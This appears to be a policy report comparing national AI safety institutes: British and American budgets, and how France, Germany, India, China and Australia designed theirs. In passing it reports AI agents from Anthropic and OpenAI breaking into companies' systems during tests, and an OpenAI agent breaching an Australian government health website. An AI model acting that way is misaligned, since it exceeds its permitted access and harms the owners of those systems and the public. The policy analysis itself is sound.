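The American institute's $10 million budget is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press. That implies roughly $80 million, or about £60 million, a year for Britain. The ratio is a journalist's and not official, but it fits the size of the two organisations. It is also a fairer comparison than setting the £500 million against the $10 million, which would suggest that Britain spends more than 60 times as much.

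The extra £120 million would triple the institute's annual budget if spent in a single year, or raise it by about two thirds, £40 million a year, if spread over three. Either way, the annual increase would be several times the American institute's entire budget.

The best official figure for British staff comes from Narayan, who said in October that the institute had "over a hundred" technical experts. The American government has not given a comparable number, and the October 2024 count by Araujo and colleagues is too old to use. The Associated Press still called the American centre tiny in November 2026. The British institute certainly has far more staff, but the available figures don't allow an exact ratio.

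### Why one institute fared better

Neither institute was created by statute, so legal basis cannot explain the difference. The lack of a statute may explain why both governments could rename and rearrange their institutes so easily. An American law might have helped if it had required the centre to publish its results, but a general authorisation would probably not have kept a director in office. A law does not always protect an agency either, as the administration dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency, in 2025 even though Congress had recognised it in a 1998 act.

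Money is a more plausible explanation. Britain could build a large team before its government changed, and a team of a hundred can lose a director with less disruption than a team of a dozen. The American budget was small under both Biden and Trump, so this weakness existed before the troubles of 2026. But funding is partly a result of political support. British ministers kept funding their institute because they valued it.

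The British institute was more stable than the American one, although its parent ministry lasted less than four years and the American institute's parent, NIST, dates from 1901. The British institute was probably helped by a second connection, to Downing Street, which existed from the start and survived each change of prime minister.

Both bodies had support from more than one party. A Conservative government created the British institute, and Labour kept it under two prime ministers. In the United States, Republicans co-sponsored the 2024 bill, and every member of the House committee backed the 2026 bill. But neither bill became law, and American support was concentrated in Congress, while the people who could dismiss the centre's director worked for the president.

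Their usefulness to security agencies seems to explain fairly well why both institutes survived. When a new government took over, each kept its tests for weapons and cyber-attack but lost work on subjects that government cared about less. The British institute also had results to show. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the ministry's annual report, say it had found dozens of weaknesses in frontier models before their release. But serving security agencies could also make an institute easier to replace. If testing is mainly for national security, an American president can give the work to the NSA, as EO 14409 partly does.

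Political leadership explains most of the remaining difference. Trump's administration associated the institute it inherited with Biden's order and with regulation, whereas Labour had no such objection to the one Sunak had set up. This explanation becomes circular if the only evidence of a leader's support is how well the institute did, but two episodes allow a slightly better test. Burnham gave the institute a more prominent position and more money before he took much personal interest in AI, so a prime minister's enthusiasm was not essential. Trump's administration took up testing in 2026 without making the centre any more stable, so a government can want models tested without wanting a particular body to do it.

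A reasonable reading is that the British institute did better because successive governments accepted it and paid for enough staff to make it useful. Two cases cannot prove this, and the six possible causes cannot be separated because Britain had more money, a closer link to its leader and a friendlier change of government all at once. The cases also affect each other, since an American request interrupted British access to new models. Japan offers a small check on the legal argument, because its institute also lacks a statute and has still won a much larger budget. The governing party has changed only once in both Britain and the United States since the institutes opened, and the next change could reverse the comparison.

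## What did the bodies founded later copy, and what did they change?

France, India and China set up similar bodies in early 2025. Australia announced an institute that November and opened it in 2026, and Germany started one in August 2026. All five governments could study the British and American institutes first. They mostly kept the idea of a technical body that does not regulate, but left out the expensive part, a large new research team employed by the government.

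| Founder | Start | Form | Who does the technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 31 January 2025 | Joint institute of existing bodies | Its four members |
| India | January 2025 | Hub | Partner institutions |
| China | February 2025 | Association | Its member institutions |
| Australia | 2026 | Part of the industry department | Its own specialists and outside partners |
| Germany | 31 August 2026 | "Virtual" institute for now | Two federal agencies |

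### France and Germany: institutes made from existing agencies

France opened its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, less than two weeks before it hosted the Paris summit. The institute's four members, according to LNE (2025), are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the digital regulation unit PEReN, and LNE itself, the national measurement laboratory. The government did not create a new legal body for the institute.

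The French and British institutes differed mainly in staffing, since neither has a legal identity of its own. Britain recruited researchers, while France gave the work to people already employed by the member bodies. France had some experience to draw on, as LNE had by its own count carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics, although checking that a system works well differs from finding out whether it can help an attacker.

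The national security secretariat in the Prime Minister's office and the state's directorate for enterprise jointly lead France's INESIA, according to Indiplomacy. Security and business officials therefore share control, whereas Britain had tried to separate testing from promotion. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, said the institute would build trust so that people could use AI with confidence. The Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) gives the same reason for the institute.

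INESIA took a year to publish a plan. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026) describes eleven projects for 2026 and 2027, many meant to help regulators. INESIA will supply evaluation tools to the national authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act (France has at least 16). It will also build an open library for judging how well software detects AI-generated text, images, sound and video. ANSSI leads a project to test the security of AI products, including by simulating break-ins.

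Other projects are closer to the British institute's work. The members want to collect test data on severe risks, assess ways of reducing them, and do the same for AI agents. The British institute had been publishing its own findings on hacking since 2024, so LeMagIT overstated the problem when it wrote that, for cyber-attack and for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, outsiders generally have to rely on what developers say about their own models. But that reliance helps explain why France wanted to be able to run its own tests.

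LeMagIT also found that INESIA had set no public dates for its most important outputs. At least one member, Inria, has received money directly. It launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, as LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reported in October.

**Germany** openly based its plan for an institute on the British one. On 8 June 2026, its National Security Council decided to set up the institute, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with exceptional hacking ability. The German government at first had no access to Mythos. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted world-class experts who could test such models quickly and advise the government, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*.

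Germany chose a structure much closer to the French one. For now the institute consists of staff and resources at two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers attacks on AI systems and misuse of them, and the Federal Network Agency covers unintended faults, such as medical software that misses a tumour. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* points out that some cases do not fit this division, and mentions the Anthropic and OpenAI models that broke into real companies' systems during tests. The break-ins were cyber-attacks, but they were also unintended. Loss of control over a capable model will often combine the two, so the agencies will have to work closely together on one of the risks that the British institute was founded to study.

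Japan's institute also calls itself virtual, but nothing indicates that Germany copied it. Germany does not intend to keep its current arrangement, and its digital ministry has promised a second phase with more staff and a wider range of subjects.

*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry and other interest groups wanted the institute kept clearly apart from regulators so that developers would trust it. Germany gave the institute no regulatory tasks, but both of its founding agencies are regulators, and the government plans to make the Federal Network Agency the main German enforcer of the AI Act. A company might reasonably wonder whether the agency's enforcement staff will see its test results. This is less of a problem for frontier models, because the European Commission supervises those.

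Pay is a harder problem. A German rule generally bars bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom (2026), the trade association for digital companies, proposed turning the institute into a state-owned limited company. It also asked for a law to exempt the institute from the pay rule and, later, to give it access to classified information. Pralle and colleagues also favour considering a company. Britain raised pay inside a ministry, so a company is not the only solution, but a company might protect the institute from a reorganisation like the one that abolished the British institute's parent department in 2026.

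Bitkom wants Germany to follow the British approach "as closely as possible", according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*. So far Germany has copied the British institute's purpose and its lack of regulatory powers. In September, Wählisch (2026) wrote in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government had not yet settled many of the questions that will determine what the institute can achieve.

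### India and China: networks with a wider purpose

The Indian debate began with doubts about whether the country needed an institute. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, describes two camps.

Supporters thought an institute would give India a voice in global standards, which a few rich countries might otherwise write. They also thought it could encourage other developing countries to follow and give the government testing skills it lacked. Sceptics in industry and government expected another bureaucracy in a field already crowded with ministries. Some also suspected that India was considering an institute only because Western countries wanted one.

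Chaudhuri traces much of this scepticism to a belief that institutes make rules, which was wrong about at least the first three. His own argument does not depend on that belief. Officials who had negotiated for India in an earlier international forum on AI told him that access to computing power mattered at least as much to them as safety. An institute designed around the worries of countries that already had plenty of computing power would leave out half of what these officials wanted.

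He therefore proposed a body that need not be called an institute. It would be based perhaps in a leading technical university and connect to existing groups of researchers and start-ups. It would offer laboratories and cheap computing to people working on farming, water or health, and leave regulation to the ministries. Technologists from Kenya or Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans, adapting open models with data collected in India and in countries with similar conditions.

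Chaudhuri's plan would probably have attracted more countries than a laboratory for weapons tests. Its weakness is that he explains how to build useful AI in much more detail than how to find out whether a model is dangerous. He wanted the plan to meet the safety needs set out at Bletchley but described no tests, and he called the essay a set of "loose thoughts".

The Indian government launched its institute in January 2025 as a hub that works through partner institutions. The hub resembles Chaudhuri's proposal, but that doesn't show that his essay led to it. The government kept the word "institute" and several of the usual tasks. *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, 2024) had reported plans to develop standards, identify risks, share information with other countries and give Indian companies evaluation tools. According to Tech Policy Press, the institute was also due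 to sit within the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for building up the country's AI. This makes safety part of a growth policy from the start, as in Japan.

**China** also built on existing institutions. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, links them and represents them abroad. It copied the early institutes' diplomatic role, because foreign governments wanted a counterpart to talk to, but left research to its members. It is separate from the Chinese AI Safety Network of 2024.

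An association can represent laboratories with quite different programmes without requiring them to merge. But a foreign government that wants to know how well China tests its models has to ask about each member laboratory.

### Australia: first an institute, then a regulator

Australia's institute came closest to the British form. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has its own technical specialists. In November 2025, industry minister Tim Ayres presented it as a commitment the country had made at Seoul in May 2024 (Australian Government).

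Australia’s AI Safety Institute has three goals:

- to analyse and test new models and applications;
- to help regulators and agencies respond to new risks and harms;
- to shape the development and governance of AI in Australia's interests.

The second goal is the main difference from the British plan. Australia relies on existing laws about privacy, consumer protection, online safety, work and discrimination, and the institute advises the bodies that apply them. A separate organisation, the National AI Centre, turns the institute's findings into advice for companies, so the testers do not also have to promote adoption.

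By July 2026 the institute had begun testing frontier systems and finished a project on the risks that arise when several AI agents interact, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. It was also working on alignment with CSIRO, the national science agency. The ministers did not name the systems or report any results, so this is better evidence of what the institute worked on than of what it achieved.

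When the Australian government announced its AI safety institute, a group of Australian experts campaigning for AI safety asked for the institute to focus on risks that could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland said its leader should know frontier AI safety and have credibility in Silicon Valley, because they would have to recruit scarce staff and negotiate with companies for access (EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025)).

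The government took only part of this advice. It appointed Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, who plans to study immediate harms, especially to vulnerable people, as well as frontier risks. The budget is small for such a broad programme. Pulse+IT's *New AI safety institute to launch* (2025) gives the government's commitment as A$29.9 million, while Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, gives A$29.4 million over four years and doubts that it is enough.

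Weatherall puts spending on Australia's institute at about A$7.4 million a year, Singapore's at about A$11 million and Canada's at about A$10 million. The campaigners say the British institute received £66 million a year. Australia's budget can pay for a small, capable team, but that team cannot test every new model for several kinds of severe risk and also watch for harms across the economy. The institute will have to choose what to cover, or leave much of the work to its partners.

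The British institute is one of the Australian institute's partners. On 25 May 2026, ministers from the two countries signed a memorandum in Canberra. The institutes agreed to share information about what frontier models can do, including in cyber-attack and defence, to exchange research findings and to develop good practice in evaluation (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). The memorandum also allows them to exchange staff.

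The staff exchanges may be the most useful part for Australia, because people who have tested a dozen models know things that do not appear in reports. The ministers did not promise Australians access to the unreleased models that developers supply to Britain, and Britain may not be free to offer it. Australia's institute therefore works with some frontier developers under separate memorandums.

Six months later, on 10 November 2026, the Australian government went further than Britain had by announcing that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and create a regulator to enforce them. Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and follow updated standards. They would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Piper Alderman's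 *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The institute would give the regulator technical advice, and the regulator would impose the penalties.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese presented Australia's AI safety regulator as a response to an OpenAI agent's break-in to a government health website. The breach happened in June, but OpenAI told the government only in September, as Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports. By July, however, the government had already dropped voluntary standards in favour of mandatory ones, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The breach probably explains the regulator's timing and its emphasis on incidents better than it explains the decision to regulate.

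If Parliament passes the law, Australia will have an authority that can act on its institute's findings, which Britain lacks. Australia would also keep its testers out of enforcement, unlike the European AI Office. The government has not defined a frontier company, a serious risk or an independent evaluation, and there was no bill when it made the announcement. Companies may be less candid with advisers who work beside a regulator. A parliamentary committee has suggested limiting how the government can use what companies disclose voluntarily, and ministers have agreed to explore the idea.

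### Did the second wave arrive?

In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues raised the possibility that a second wave of institutes would give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI. They thought France might start this wave at its 2025 summit, and that such institutes might appeal to more countries, especially developing ones.

The politics of 2025 largely went as they expected. President Macron dropped the summit's focus on safety, according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, and India's summit a year later was broader still. France justified its institute as a way to create trust, China put "development" in the name of its association, and India placed its institute inside a national AI programme. In December 2025, Chaudhuri still described adoption and public benefit as the basis of India's approach, according to ANI's *India's approach to AI rooted in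 public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025).

The later bodies changed their justification more than their work. France's roadmap covers cybersecurity, severe risks and agents, and several of its projects help regulators enforce a law that many companies consider a burden on innovation. The later bodies were also not the first to tie safety to adoption, since Japan had done so from the beginning. Not many developing countries followed India's example.

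Australia and Germany, the latest founders, fit the prediction least. Germany wants its institute to assess opportunities as well as risks, but founded it because it could not judge a model that was unusually good at hacking. Australia started with a broad mandate and within a year was planning compulsory evaluations. Models had become more dangerous and some had caused incidents, so ministers saw severe risks as more urgent than they had at the Paris summit. The second wave looks more like a change of mood in 2025 than a lasting type of institute, though five bodies are very few to judge by.

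Later institutes were more closely connected to regulation than Araujo and colleagues foresaw. The first institutes were founded partly to learn before governments made laws. By 2026, France had the AI Act to apply and Australia was preparing its own rules, and both needed people who could advise the enforcers.

### What a country with few specialists can do

Most countries have no leading AI developer and could not hire a hundred technical experts even if they had the money. Their cheapest choice is to rely on results from abroad, such as Britain's published findings on Mythos.

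But a reader abroad sees only what the testers publish, and the testers may lose access, as Britain did for part of autumn 2026. Someone also has to judge whether a result applies at home. A hospital system with old software may be at risk from a model that failed against a well-defended network. So even a country that relies on published results needs a few people who understand the tests and a way for them to warn whoever runs the hospitals.

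Foreign institutes are unlikely to be good at **testing in local languages**. The network's joint exercises showed that automatic grading is not enough. The work needs careful native speakers more than machine-learning experts, and it can begin with already public models. This testing is better at finding unreliable safeguards than at measuring the most dangerous abilities, which depend little on the language of the question.

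Specialising lets a small team become good at one thing. Australia's project on interacting agents was a sensible choice because few others had studied the subject and an outside research group, the Gradient Institute, could share the work. France may do the same with tools for checking detectors of AI-generated content. A specialist still depends on others to cover everything else. A small country would be wise to choose a subject it needs itself, so that the work is useful even if nobody offers anything in return.

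**Pooling work regionally** should suit Europe best, since its countries already share a law and an AI Office. On 17 July 2026 France and Germany agreed that their institutes would cooperate on evaluating the most advanced models and help strengthen the AI Office. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) reports that they named no projects or funding. Chaudhuri's shared laboratory would pool work among developing countries, with India paying for much of the equipment. A pooled team can afford better staff and computers, but its members have to agree on what to test first and who may see the results.

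A large market does not guarantee access to models. In June 2026 The Decoder found no official statement that the EU had arranged with Anthropic or OpenAI to test their frontier models for cyber risks, although the EU is a far larger market than Britain. Since August the Commission has had legal powers to demand access, which smaller countries outside the EU cannot easily match.

A country can also make rules about incidents without being able to test frontier models. Australia could judge without a laboratory that three months was too long to wait for news of a break-in. Requiring companies to report such incidents costs a government little, provided the companies want to keep doing business there and the agency that receives the reports has someone who understands them.
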